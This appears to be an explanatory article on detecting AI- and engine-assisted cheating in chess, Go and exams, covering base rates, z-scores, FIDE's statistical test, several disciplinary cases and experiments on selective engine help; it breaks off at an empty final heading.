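# Detecting AI-assisted cheating in online competitions and exams

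## What a detection result can show

AI-assisted cheating in an online competition or exam means submitting moves, code or answers from a forbidden program as one's own. In chess the program is a chess engine, software that plays far better than any human. In programming contests and remote exams it is usually a language model, an AI system that writes text and code on request. Chess.com, the largest chess site, closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, according to its monthly update, *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). The total includes other offences, such as losing games on purpose to get weaker opponents. About 90% of the site's closures are automatic, according to Korley's *Titled Review Process Explained* (2025).

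In nearly all these cases, the organiser has to infer AI help from the finished work, and perhaps from some records of how it was produced, because they do not see the help itself.

Investigators can infer AI-assisted cheating from four kinds of signal. The first is quality beyond the person's level, as when a club player who has lost to masters for years plays almost flawlessly for a weekend. The second is similarity, either to what a machine produces or to somebody else's entry, as when two contestants submit programs with the same peculiar bug. (AI text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote an essay, also look for similarity.) The third is process data, which record how the person produced the work. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, mentions clicks, changes of window focus and the timing of moves; in an exam, a clear example is a long answer that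 arrives in a single paste. The fourth is direct supervision, which means watching the person. Chess.com requires two cameras for most of its prize events, and a proctor may ask the player to get up and show the room, according to the site's help page, *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*.

Only supervision has much chance of catching someone in the act of using AI, and even a camera covers only part of a room. Other methods rely on a judgement that an honest person would be unlikely to produce this work in this way. Estimating how unlikely, and what that implies about whether the person cheated, takes some arithmetic.

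### Measuring how unusual a result is

Any test for cheating can flag honest participants or miss cheats. Its false positive rate is the share of honest participants it flags, and its sensitivity is the share of cheats it flags. For a given test, moving the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other. Chess.com describes its rate of false positives as "intentional" on its help page, explaining that a threshold high enough to avoid nearly all of them would leave tens of thousands of cheats playing.

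The third quantity is the base rate, the share of participants who cheat, which does not depend on the test.

To place a threshold, statisticians often put results on a common scale, the z-score. It counts how many standard deviations a result lies above what one expects of an honest participant:

$$z = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article for tournament officials, Kenneth Regan explains z-scores with coin flips. Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, and his model underlies the cheating tests of the International Chess Federation (FIDE). In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 55 heads is z = 1 and 70 heads is z = 4. Chess moves behave in roughly the same way. A strong amateur, rated near 2100, picks the engine's top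 move about 50 times in 100, and over enough moves the deviations from that expectation form the same bell curve.

Under the bell curve, honest play reaches z = 2 about once in 44 tries, z = 3 once in 741, z = 4 once in 31,574 and z = 5 once in about 3.5 million. These frequencies are right only if the model correctly predicts how well the player would perform honestly. If a teenager has improved a great deal since the last rating update, the prediction is too low, and their ordinary play gets a high z-score.

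### Why "1 in 30,000" is not the chance of innocence

An honest player has a 1 in 30,000 chance of scoring z = 4 or higher. This figure is easily mistaken for the chance that a player with such a score is honest, which also depends on how many players cheated. If nobody could have cheated, the chance that the player is honest is 100%, however unusual the score.

Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) applies the term to a public accusation against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura over an online winning streak. Regan (2013) wrote in *Littlewood's Law*, "The computed odds are not the odds of cheating". He wrote that they estimate how often a policy of punishing people on such results will punish wrongly.

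In his 2025 article for officials, Regan gives the example of 10,000 people taking a test that is 99.9% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The one person who is ill tests positive, but so do about ten healthy people, since 0.1% of 9,999 is about ten. The odds are therefore about ten to one that someone who tests positive is healthy. Regan chose the disease rate to match the estimate he hears most often for cheating in face-to-face chess, which he thinks is about right, perhaps a little low.

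In online chess, Regan puts the base rate of cheating nearer 2%. At that rate, a pool of 10,000 players contains 200 cheats and 9,800 honest players. An honest player has a 1 in 31,574 chance of reaching a threshold of z = 4, so testing the whole pool would flag about 0.3 honest players on average, or roughly one for every three times the test is run. Nobody knows how many of the 200 cheats would reach z = 4, because many will have used the engine only now and then. If 5% do, the test catches 10 and misses 190.

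So a flag is about 32 to 1 in favour of guilt, and 95% of the cheating goes unseen. The general rule is

$$\text{odds of guilt after a flag} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity}}{(1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

The table applies it to 10,000 players under several assumptions. Its last row uses a cheating rate of 1 in 200, the low end of the range of 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 that *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2023) gave for online play.

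| Test | Base rate | Sensitivity | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Odds after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% accurate | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 10 to 1 for innocence |
| z = 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.32 | 6 to 1 for innocence |
| z = 4 | 2% | 100% | 200 | 0.31 | 640 to 1 for guilt |
| z = 4 | 2% | 5% | 10 | 0.31 | 32 to 1 for guilt |
| z = 4 | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.32 | 8 to 1 for guilt |

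The same score on the same test points to innocence in one hall and to guilt on one website.

Regan gets odds of about 600 to 1 that a player who reaches z = 4 online cheated. If honest scores follow the bell curve, those odds fall to about 64 to 1 at 10% sensitivity and 32 to 1 at 5%, because the test catches fewer cheats but raises just as many false alarms. Regan argued in 2022 that low sensitivity makes no difference, because when a test catches only a tenth of the cheats, a brilliant honest player is generally also only a tenth as likely to reach z = 4. That would be right for a test that scores everybody low, but 1 in 31,574 honest players is supposed to reach z = 4 whatever the test's sensitivity.

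The difference affects what an organiser may do next. Odds of 32 to 1 mean that one flagged player in 33 is innocent, which gives about 97% confidence. Regan interprets "comfortable satisfaction", a standard of proof common in sports arbitration, as 99% to 99.9% confidence. Without other evidence, a z-score of 4 would meet that standard if the test caught every cheat, but not if it caught only one in twenty.

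### Searching many players

The calculation assumes that someone tested a defined group and counted every flag. But accusations usually begin when someone notices a startling performance and then asks how unlikely it was. They are therefore subject to the look-elsewhere effect, in which a search across many people or events is almost certain to find some rare-looking results by chance.

An unusual test result is weaker evidence of cheating when the player was tested because they had done unusually well. Regan compares this to a bag of 100 marbles, one of which is especially shiny. Drawing that marble blindly takes luck, but someone who spills out the whole bag and picks the marble that catches their eye will probably get it. Likewise, if someone in a 100-player event draws attention by doing unusually well, and a test then returns z = 2.5 (about 1 in 160), Regan advises doing "absolutely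 nothing". An honest professional who enters 150 tournaments in a career has nearly an 80% chance of producing at least one 1-in-100 performance.

Across a whole sport, some honest players regularly reach z = 4. Regan counts roughly 100,000 player entries a year in notable events, meaning those for which at least some game records survive. The chance of an honest player reaching z = 4 is 1 in 31,574, so about three entries a year should do so even if nobody cheats.

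The base rate and the look-elsewhere effect overlap, so discounting a result in full for both would be a mistake. A count over all 10,000 players already includes the honest ones who got lucky. The look-elsewhere effect needs a separate warning when an accuser presents a single result without any record of how many others they looked at first.

Evidence of another kind helps most in such a case. Regan's formula combines two z-scores with equal weight by adding them and dividing by √2. If the moves and the interface data each give z = 3.5, the combined score is 4.95, or about 1 in 2.7 million. This works only if the two scores are independent among honest players, which has to be checked. For example, a player who faces a run of easy positions will both move faster and match the engine more often, so the two scores partly reflect the same thing.

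Physical evidence can count for more than either. Hardly any honest players have a phone in their pocket at the board, so very few innocent players would have both a phone and a high z-score. Regan notes that green sneakers are also rare but have nothing to do with cheating. Picking out such a detail after the fact doesn't strengthen an accusation.

### Who really cheated

All of this assumes that the error rates are known. Measuring them would require a large group of people and a true list of which ones cheated, and no such list exists outside experiments. When Chess.com disqualified two titled players (holders of master-level titles), Rensch (2015) conceded in *Cheating On Chess.com* that there can never be complete proof of online cheating without a confession. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) likewise found no direct evidence of online cheating in Go beyond rare admissions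 and the gut feelings of strong players.

The cases that organisers confirm are skewed towards obvious cheating. Chess.com says its automatic closures are the clearest cases. Korley explains that a titled player's account stays open unless a committee votes unanimously that the evidence of cheating is conclusive. This is a sensible way to protect innocent players, but it means that a detector's 90% success rate on a list of confirmed cheats applies only to the obvious ones.

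Video games offer a rare chance to see how many players a list of detected cheaters can miss, because reviewers can replay a match and watch a player aim through walls. For *AntiCheatPT* (2025), reviewers manually checked a sample of 50 recordings of Counter-Strike 2 matches in which the official system had banned at least one player. Of the banned players, 92.6% had cheated, but the bans covered only 24.7% of the cheaters the reviewers found. The reviewers counted a player as a cheater only when the evidence was beyond reasonable doubt. These rates may differ for chess and exams, and exams can't be checked the same way because reviewers can't replay one to see a second screen.

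Missed cheats also inflate the measured false alarm rate, because they are labelled "honest" in the data. When a new detector correctly flags one of them, the result counts as a false alarm. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) acknowledges this problem in its own test set for shooting games. The researchers checked updated ban lists 65 days later and found that some of the "honest" players had since been banned. Such a check can correct some of the labels, but only for cheats whom the official system eventually caught.

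Appeals also give a partial view of how often detection is wrong. According to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the site closed about 314,000 accounts in the first three months of 2025, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. This is weak evidence of a low error rate, because most players whose accounts are closed do not appeal, and an innocent casual player may just go elsewhere. The company that closed the accounts also decides the appeals, and its methods are confidential. The 0.2% is a share of reviewed appeals, whereas a false positive rate is the share of all honest players who are wrongly flagged.

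The remaining evidence is confessions, of which Chess.com has received hundreds. Some are convincingly specific, such as a grandmaster's admission that he used an engine from around move 17 of a particular game. Others consist mostly of an apology and a request for the account back. In 2015 Rensch told the two accused players that if they denied cheating, they would no longer be welcome on the site. If they admitted it, they would get a new account, anonymous if they wished, with at least a year's ban from the weekly prize event. These terms gave an innocent player who wanted to keep playing a good reason to confess. One of the two insisted publicly that he had never used a program.

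Innocent people may admit to cheating to avoid a worse penalty. *Pleading Innocents* describes a 2012 experiment in which Edkins and Dervan had 76 students solve logic problems next to an accomplice of the researchers, who asked some of them for forbidden help. An experimenter then told every student that the pair had given the same wrong answers, with less than a 4% chance of coincidence. Students could take a deal, which meant admitting cheating and losing their credit for taking part, or go before a review board that supposedly found 80% to 90% of people guilty and could impose ethics training as well as the loss of credit. The deal was taken by 89.2% of the guilty students and 56.4% of the innocent ones.

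In the earlier calculation, a confession obtained this way would multiply the odds of guilt by only 89.2/56.4, or about 1.6. The stakes in the experiment were small, and a grandmaster with a reputation to lose might resist longer than a student who could lose an hour's credit. In a much smaller experiment from 1978, none of eight innocent students accepted a similar deal. Still, a confession made in response to an offer of leniency is much weaker evidence than one that includes details the accuser did not have.

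The base rate of cheating is no easier to pin down, but it can be estimated without identifying anyone. Chess.com's *Chess.com Fair Play Report* on Titled Tuesday, its weekly prize event for titled players, used a model to predict how many players would beat expectations by chance, and then counted how many did. The surplus, divided by the number of entrants, was almost always below 2%. This estimate depends on the model and misses the many cheats whose results do not stand out. In *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, the site's news writer TarjeiJS reports that over a year the site closed the accounts of 3.6% of the 674 players who had overperformed at least once and 0.7% of the 3,666 who never had. That is about 24 and 26 players respectively, so about half of those whose accounts were closed had never overperformed.

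Surveys give much higher numbers. In 2024, Schu and Haller surveyed 1,924 German club players for *Cheating and Doping in Chess*, using a method that kept individual cheaters from being identified. Each respondent thought of someone's birthday and answered a harmless question if it fell in the first ten days of the month, or a question about cheating if it didn't. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no", not which question had been answered, and subtracted the number of yeses they expected from the harmless question. They estimated that 6.2% had cheated online in the past twelve months (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 9.3%) and 7.1% in person.

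The in-person figure is several hundred times Regan's, partly because the survey counts anyone who cheated even once in a year, with an engine or any other unauthorised source, while Regan applies his rate to one player in one event. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The survey's estimate is also sensitive to careless answers. Around 16% of respondents should have said yes because of the birthday question alone, and if another 2% ticked yes by mistake, the estimate would rise by three percentage points. However, self-reports can include people no detector flagged, whereas closure figures cannot. With a base rate of 6.2%, the flag that gave odds of 32 to 1 in favour of cheating would give odds of about 100 to 1.

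Deciding in advance who cheats makes it possible to check whether accusations are right. In *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, Pinhata describes a small tournament in which the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon did this. Before each round, Smerdon told certain players that they would receive engine suggestions at critical moments, and afterwards everyone could stake points on accusing an opponent. The accusations were right 69% of the time. When more than 4,000 people judged seven finished games with engines at hand, they were right about 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Players in the tournament were more suspicious when they had blundered themselves, but not when their opponents had played more engine moves.

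## FIDE's two-stage statistical test for chess

The quickest way to check a suspect's game is to count how often the player chose the move a chess engine ranks first. A high count does not by itself prove cheating, because honest players can also produce one, depending on how strong they are and which positions they faced. FIDE now relies on a test that Kenneth Regan began building in 2006, during a world championship match in which one side published such a count.

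### Counting matches

Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov were playing that match to reunify the world title after a 13-year split. Topalov's team accused Kramnik of consulting an engine during trips to his private bathroom, and Kramnik forfeited the fifth game in protest. On 4 October, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, issued a press release with "coincidence statistics" comparing Kramnik's moves with those of the program Fritz 9. In the five games they had played, about 78% of Kramnik's moves matched Fritz's first choice.

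*How to Catch a Chess Cheater* (Goldowsky, 2014) lists three unknowns: how long Fritz had spent on each move, which can change the move it selects; how many of Kramnik's moves were forced; and how often a top grandmaster's moves usually match Fritz's. Without that usual rate, there was no way to tell whether Kramnik's 78% was high.

Players of any strength will usually match the engine on forced moves. When an opponent captures a queen, for example, almost any player who can recapture will do so, and so will the engine. The FIDE Ethics Commission's *Motivation*, a 2018 document giving the reasons for two later cheating verdicts, calls the 78% a false comparison because most of the 32 relevant moves were forced and several other positions had two or more equally good moves. The commission sanctioned Topalov and Danailov for making unsubstantiated accusations. It also sanctioned the grandmaster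 Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, who had accused an opponent in 2009 because the opponent's moves were the first choices of another engine, Rybka.

A player's strength affects the match rate less than one might expect. By Regan's figures, someone rated 1400, an ordinary club player, should choose a modern engine's top move 39% of the time, and someone rated 2800, about world champion level, 61%. Forcing games can raise a player's expected rate by a good part of that difference. The FIDE/ACP Anti-Cheating Committee's *Proposal* (2014), an early version of FIDE's procedure written with the professional players' association, gives the example of a player rated 2300, whose expected rate is usually 50% or 51% but could rise to 60% in a run of forcing games.

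A similar dispute arose in the board game Go in 2018, when the Israeli team protested about Carlo Metta's game for Italy against Reem Ben David in the Pandanet Go European Team Championship, an online league. The league manager, Jonas Egeberg, compared Metta's moves with those of the Go program Leela. His explanation is in a forum thread about the case, Spight and Kirby's *Decision*. Between moves 50 and 150, he counted a match whenever Metta's move was among Leela's top three and no more than 5% worse than its top move. The match rate was 70% to 80% in several of Metta's face-to-face games and 98% in the game against Israel, which would be 49 of his 50 moves. This measure is much looser than the one in the Kramnik dispute because it counts agreement with any of three moves.

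Vazquez Nunez recounts that the league voided Metta's results and banned him from the rest of the event. Forum members asked why Egeberg had chosen moves 50 to 150 and why he had not checked Metta's other online games. A contributor to the *Decision* thread then analysed Metta's win over Andrey Kulkov, a former European champion. Metta played one of Leela's top three choices on 43 of 50 moves, and Kulkov did so on 40. Kulkov played Leela's first choice more often, 34 times to Metta's 31.

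In *Decision*, another contributor, jlt, tried a baseline of 89%, the rate someone on the forum had found for a player of about Metta's strength. At that rate, a player would match at least 49 of 50 moves about 2% of the time, and the league had already played 60 games, so one such result was to be expected. If the right baseline is 80%, the top of the range for Metta's face-to-face games, the chance of 49 or more matches is about 1 in 5,000. The case depended on how many matches an honest player would have made in this game, and nobody had a good way to estimate that.

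In its *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, the PGETC Appeals Commission reversed the verdict. The commission thought the suspicion understandable and Egeberg's decision honest, but found the analysis weak and the charge not proven beyond reasonable doubt. It recommended stricter rules for online events, such as filming the players.

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015) looked for false positives on a larger scale, in 120,000 chess games from before 2005, when engine help was much harder to get. *Computer move?*, a review of cheating detection in chess by the economics consultancy Oxera, reports that at least 92 players would have come under suspicion. Oxera attributes this result to Regan's system with a threshold of 1 in 300,000, but a test with that false positive rate should flag only about one of the 240,000 individual performances in these games. Either the rule that flagged 92 players was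 far looser, or honest players' scores deviate widely from the bell curve.

### Screening everyone

Regan's system is meant to supply the missing baseline. Its first stage, screening, covers every player in a tournament and can produce results within an hour of the games finishing. The software records how often each player chose the engine's top move and the player's average centipawn loss, which is how much worse their moves were than the engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. It compares both with what is normal for the player's rating and combines them into one number, the Raw Outlier Index.

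The index uses the same scale as Regan's coin-flip example. The expected score is 50, whatever the player's rating, and the standard deviation is 5. About 1 in 750 honest players scores 65 or higher. Regan treats 65 as an amber alert, 70 as orange and 75 as red.

Screening uses the same engine settings for every player and, by default, covers all of turns 9 to 60. This guards against two mistakes that accusers often make. An engine's top choice changes as it searches, and an accuser watching it may count a match if the player's move ranked first at any moment. Accusers also tend to pick the stretch of a game that looks most suspicious, which is why the choice of moves 50 to 150 in Metta's game drew so much criticism.

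If an arbiter receives a complaint about a player whose index is below 60, Regan suggests dismissing it unless there is more specific evidence. The reports also show how well the opponents played, and a surprising series of wins often owes a lot to the opponents' mistakes. If a tournament leader has an index above 70, the arbiter can ask for a full test. An index that high is not always suspicious. In 2023, for example, Regan found an index of 75 for a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only four points from nine games.

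FIDE does not accept a screening result as evidence of cheating, because the index relies on broad averages and does not adjust for unusually easy positions.

### The full test

In the full test, the engine scores every reasonable move in each position instead of only finding the best one, which takes hours per game. Regan leaves out the first eight moves, later moves that follow known opening theory, repeated positions, everything after move 70, and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead. In one player's case before the Ethics Commission, these exclusions left 288 moves to test from nine games.

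Regan's model then predicts what an honest player of the same rating would do in each of those positions. It describes skill with three numbers. "Sensitivity" measures how well a player tells slightly better moves from slightly worse ones, "consistency" measures how well they avoid serious mistakes, and "heave" roughly measures how deeply they think. Regan set these numbers for each rating level using face-to-face games from 2010 to 2019 between players close to that level.

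The model then turns the engine's scores into a probability for every legal move. A move that is far better than the rest gets most of the probability. In Goldowsky's example, three moves that are almost equally good might each get 30%, leaving 10% for all the others.

Let *r* be the probability that the player finds the engine's first choice in a given position. Adding up *r* over all the positions gives the expected number of matches. Each position works like the flip of a biased coin, with a variance of *r*(1 − *r*), so

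$$z = \frac{\text{observed matches} - \sum r}{\sqrt{\sum r(1-r)}}$$

Suppose a player makes 200 moves that count, and *r* is 0.5 for each. The expected number of matches is 100 and the variance is 50, so the standard deviation is about 7.1. If the player matches the engine 125 times, z is 25/7.1, or about 3.5. An honest player would get at least that many matches about once in 5,000 tries.

Now suppose that 30 of those 200 positions were nearly forced, with *r* = 0.9. The expected number of matches rises to 27 + 85 = 112, and the variance falls to about 45. The same 125 matches now give z = 13/6.7, or about 1.9, which an honest player reaches roughly once in 38 tries. Regan says full tests most commonly find that the positions were more forcing than usual, which often puts a player who stood out in screening back in the normal range.

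(The Ethics Commission's explanation contains a slip here. It gives the standard deviation for even chances as the square root of half the number of positions, when it should be a quarter. With 200 positions, that would make it 10 instead of 7.1 and cut the first player's z-score to 2.5.)

The formula treats the positions as independent, but they aren't quite. A player who has seen the right plan will probably find its next few moves too, so honest players' scores vary more than the formula predicts. Regan corrects for this by lowering z by 10% to 15%, an amount he chose after millions of trials that resampled sets of games. The correction lowers the example's 3.5 to between 3.0 and 3.2, which changes the odds from 1 in 5,000 to between 1 in 750 and 1 in 1,400.

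Match counting is one of three measures. Another gives the player credit for any move that ties for best, and the third uses the average size of the player's errors, scaled to the position. Regan calculates a z-score for each measure and combines them, so someone who sometimes plays an engine's second choice can still get a high score.

To check that honest scores follow the bell curve, Regan also ran millions of randomised trials with artificial "Frankenstein players" at every rating level. The trials support the bell curve for ordinary scores and even quite rare ones. They are weaker evidence at z = 5, because a score that high should occur only once in about 3.5 million honest trials, and even several million trials would produce just a handful of examples. The trials also can't show whether a real player's rating is up to date.

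### From a score to a verdict

Published accounts differ on the threshold score. Oxera puts it at 4.5, and Regan often uses z = 4 in his examples of online play. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect that November, set it at 5.00 for face-to-face chess and 4.25 for online chess when there is no other evidence. If there is other evidence, a score of 2.50 or more can support it. FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already included the 5.00 and 2.50 thresholds. In 2014 the Anti-Cheating Committee had proposed 4.75 for statistics alone and 2.75 for statistics that support other evidence.

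The gap between 2.50 and 5.00 makes sense once one counts how many people play. If all of the roughly 100,000 player results a year came from honest players who took the full test, the bell curve would predict these numbers:

| z-score | Chance for an honest player | Honest players expected per 100,000 results | Use under FIDE's 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 | Supports other evidence |
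| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 1 | Enough alone, online |
| 4.50 | 1 in 294,000 | 0.3 | No special status |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | Enough alone, face to face |

Honest players would exceed a threshold of 2.50 more than ten times a week, which is a clear example of the look-elsewhere effect, but would exceed 5.00 only about once in 35 years.

A score of 2.50 becomes useful when there is a separate reason to suspect the player. Regan describes a case in which someone wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which an honest player has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching. He guesses that at most ten players a year dress like that, so an honest player in a sweater would reach such a score only about once in 200 years. But he adds that an official who looked for ten such oddities would accuse an innocent player once in 20 years.

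FIDE's standard of proof is "comfortable satisfaction", which comes from the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The Ethics Commission places it between the civil standard, where the more likely account wins, and the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. The more serious the charge, the closer the required proof is to the criminal standard. FIDE says that a score of 4.25 online gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play, near the top of the range that would meet the standard. By the base-rate arithmetic of the previous section, those odds are right if about 1% of players cheat and the test catches all of the cheaters. If the test catches 5% of the cheaters, the odds are closer to 50 to 1.

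Under the 2024 rules, a score above the threshold creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut if FIDE brings a case. Mark Watkins, a mathematician whom the Ethics Commission called as an independent expert in 2017, suggested that a player could present a competing statistical analysis, show that Regan had misjudged their strength, or prove that they had prepared the moves at home. These are good defences for a fast-improving junior or a well-prepared specialist, but none would be available to an honest player whose score was due only to exceptional luck.

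The Ethics Commission heard from Watkins in the first two FIDE disciplinary cases to take statistical evidence into account. Both cases also involved suspicious behaviour. Ivan Tetimov, rated 2158, scored eight points from nine games at a tournament in Benidorm in 2014. He kept his thumb over his left ear during the last two hours of the ninth game. Afterwards he let the arbiter look into his right ear but refused to let him check the left. Arcangelo Ricciardi, rated 1829, was leading a tournament in Imperia in 2015 when a metal detector went off. He was wearing a pendant with wires running to a small box under his armpit. He called it a lucky charm and would not allow a closer look.

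Regan gave both players some benefit of the doubt about their strength, testing Tetimov as a 2260-rated player and Ricciardi as a 1968-rated player. Their combined scores were still about 4.5 and 4.4. The commission thought the evidence against Ricciardi was probably sufficient without the statistics, but said it might have had to acquit Tetimov without them. It banned both for two years.

Tetimov's score depended a good deal on the engine. Three of the four engines Regan used gave scores between 4.50 and 4.69, but Stockfish gave 3.00. A score of 4.69 is about a thousand times rarer than 3.00 in honest play. The commission called the Stockfish result "slightly anomalous" and relied on the others. Since all four scores were above the level needed to support other evidence, the disagreement probably didn't change the outcome. A similar disagreement would matter much more in a case that rested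 on a score just over 5.

### The Shevchenko case

FIDE can also find a player guilty without statistical evidence. In October 2024 the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko was playing in person at the Spanish Team Championship. His opponents found his behaviour suspicious from the start, and arbiters who watched him noticed that he kept returning to the same toilet cubicle. On 13 October someone found a phone in a restroom with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it, because a guest needed it to answer at night.

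Shevchenko confessed within days. According to the FIDE Ethics and Disciplinary Commission's *Decision Case No* (2025), he admitted going to the toilet several times during his game against Francisco Vallejo Pons and using the phone to open the app of the chess site Lichess. He said he stopped leaving the table around moves 29 and 30. His confession was much more specific than some online confessions, which are hard to interpret because they are bare apologies.

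Regan's tests gave no usable evidence against the accused player. For the Vallejo game taken by itself, three of eight tests gave results above 2.5, but FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which was prosecuting the case, accepted that it could not pick out one game and ignore the lower results. It also argued, correctly, that the results did not clear him. One game contains few moves that count, so a test on them will often miss real cheating.

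The first panel banned Shevchenko for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his grandmaster title. Both sides appealed. In August 2025 the appeal panel found him guilty "despite the lack of statistical evidence", citing his behaviour, the phone and above all the confession. It gave no weight to claims about a second phone because nobody had produced evidence of one. The panel kept the length of the ban but revoked his title. According to the dates FIDE (2025) announced, the active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026.

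### Careful cheats

Oxera mainly objects that the high threshold in Regan's system lets careful cheats through. An elite player may need help at only one or two moments in a game, which barely changes a score based on hundreds of moves. Careful cheating also makes a high scorer less likely to be guilty, because fewer cheats score high and a larger share of high scorers are honest players who got lucky.

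Analyzing more games makes it easier to detect people who cheat a little but often. In the earlier example, a player who matched the engine 60% of the time instead of the expected 50% would have z = 2.8 after 200 moves and 5.7 after 800, before the correction for dependence. The 2014 proposal allowed officials to combine several events held close together. The method works less well if the extra wins raise the player's rating, because the model then predicts better moves. Adding games also doesn't help detect a single decisive hint.

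FIDE could catch more of these players by lowering the threshold, but at z = 4 about three honest players a year would cross it. Regan says he deliberately accepted a less sensitive model in exchange for one that is robust and that he can explain to a tribunal. He considers neural networks too brittle for this. He has also resisted technology that would give arbiters full-test results on demand, because he thinks a button that returns a single number would encourage a "rush to judgment". In his view, chess has nothing like a chemical drug test, only degrees of unlikelihood that someone has to weigh against everything else.

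Because of this caution, the many scores Regan sees between 3 and 4 are not enough to convict anyone without other evidence. In 2013 he showed Goldowsky his results for the German Bundesliga, a team league in which nobody had found physical or behavioural signs of cheating. "I'll tell you, people are doing it," he said. Under the 2014 proposal, arbiters could respond to a worrying test result during a tournament by watching the player more closely, carrying out a search or moving the game elsewhere.

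## Experiments on how much engine help can be detected

According to Time, Regan acknowledges that a player who cheats only once or twice a game could gain an advantage without being detected by his test. How much this matters depends on how large the advantage is and whether another kind of test could detect such a player. Researchers have studied both questions mainly with simulated players, because in a simulation they know who cheated.

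### What one or two moves are worth

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured the advantage gained from one or two stronger moves in games between two copies of the chess engine Stockfish. Both copies played at a rating of 1500, the level of a player past the beginner stage. A third copy, rated 3190 and stronger than any human, could replace one or two of White's moves. Each average score came from a million games, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½.

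Without help, White scored 0.515, slightly more than half because White moves first. One replaced move raised the score to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. Under the chess rating system, an expected score *s* corresponds to a rating advantage of

$$400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The three scores are therefore worth 10, 151 and 266 points. One move added about 140 points and two added about 255, more than the 200 points that usually separate one class of player from the next. The timing mattered a great deal, since a single replacement at a random point did not raise White's score at all, and five random ones added only about 50 points.

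Help on this scale would barely show in a count of engine matches. In the earlier example of 200 moves, each with an even chance of a match, the standard deviation was 7.1 matches. If those moves come from nine games, one engine move per game adds at most nine matches and raises the z-score by at most 1.3. Two per game raise it by at most 2.5. Both figures are far below the z-scores FIDE accepts without other evidence, and the real increase would be smaller because the player would have found some of the engine's moves anyway.

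However, a weakened engine is a poor substitute for a human player. Stockfish lowers its strength by adding randomness to its choice of moves, but it still wins from good positions more often than people of the same rating. Keren compared the engine games with Lichess games between humans rated 1500 to 1520. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, White went on to average 0.81 in the engine games and 0.64 in the human games. The average gap across these comparisons was about 0.08. Subtracting this gap from the engines' score with one assisted move gives a human score of about 0.63, a gain of roughly 80 points. Keren treats the engine results as an approximate upper bound.

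Even the 80-point figure holds only if people play their other moves as well as usual while cheating. The tournament in which David Smerdon assigned some players to cheat suggests that they don't. Von Hippel explains in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* that the eight players met each other twice, and that the cheats could ignore the engine's suggestions but lost prize money if an opponent correctly accused them. Pinhata reports that the cheats' games improved because of the engine's moves, while their own moves got worse. Smerdon thought they were distracted and felt a little guilty, though he allowed that cheats might get better at it over time.

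A Spanish experiment used stronger players, 24 men rated 2100 to 2500. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, by Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, explains that they were assigned to play without an engine, with free use of one, or with three consultations per game. They played two-game matches without knowing their opponents' conditions. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)*, by Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García, reports that the players with free use won every game except one, which was a draw. Those with three consultations felt the help gave them no sizable advantage, and some found an engine move confusing without the moves meant to follow it.

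These are preliminary impressions from interviews, and they are compatible with a real gain. An 80-point rating advantage raises a player's expected score per game from 0.50 to 0.61. Nobody could notice that in a two-game match, but it would be valuable over a season.

### Looking at the order of moves

In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Christian Turk and Nicholas Polson of the University of Chicago propose testing when a player is accurate as well as how accurate they are. Honest players tend to play worse as positions become harder. Someone who gets help at difficult moments may play better as positions become harder, while their match rate and average centipawn loss stay normal.

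The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik also objects that averages hide selective help, according to World Chess' *Vladimir Kramnik Publishes Part Two Of His Fair Play Detection Methodology*. He proposes using many separate benchmarks, such as accuracy in time scrambles and in worse positions. Each extra benchmark gives an honest player another chance to look unusual, which is the look-elsewhere effect.

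Turk and Polson instead describe each game as a path, recording four quantities at every move: how far the game has gone, how complex the position is, how good the move is, and how many of the player's moves so far have matched the engine's. Complexity is the spread in the engine's scores for the leading moves. Quality is centipawn loss with the sign reversed, so a higher number is better.

For each of the six pairs of quantities, the test calculates a number called a Lévy area, which shows whether changes in one tend to follow changes in the other. For complexity *c* and quality *q*, it is

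$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(c_{t-1}q_t - c_t q_{t-1}\right)$$

Suppose one position in a game has complexity 1 and the others 0, and one move has quality 1 and the others 0. *A* is ½ if the good move comes one turn after the hard position, and −½ if it comes one turn before. The average quality is the same in both games, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

The test combines a game's six areas into a single measure of how far the game lies from a collection of honest games. The p-value is the share of honest games that are at least as unusual, so a p-value of 0.01 means that one honest game in 100 is at least as unusual. A single game is weak evidence, so the method accumulates results over a match.

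### Betting against an honest player

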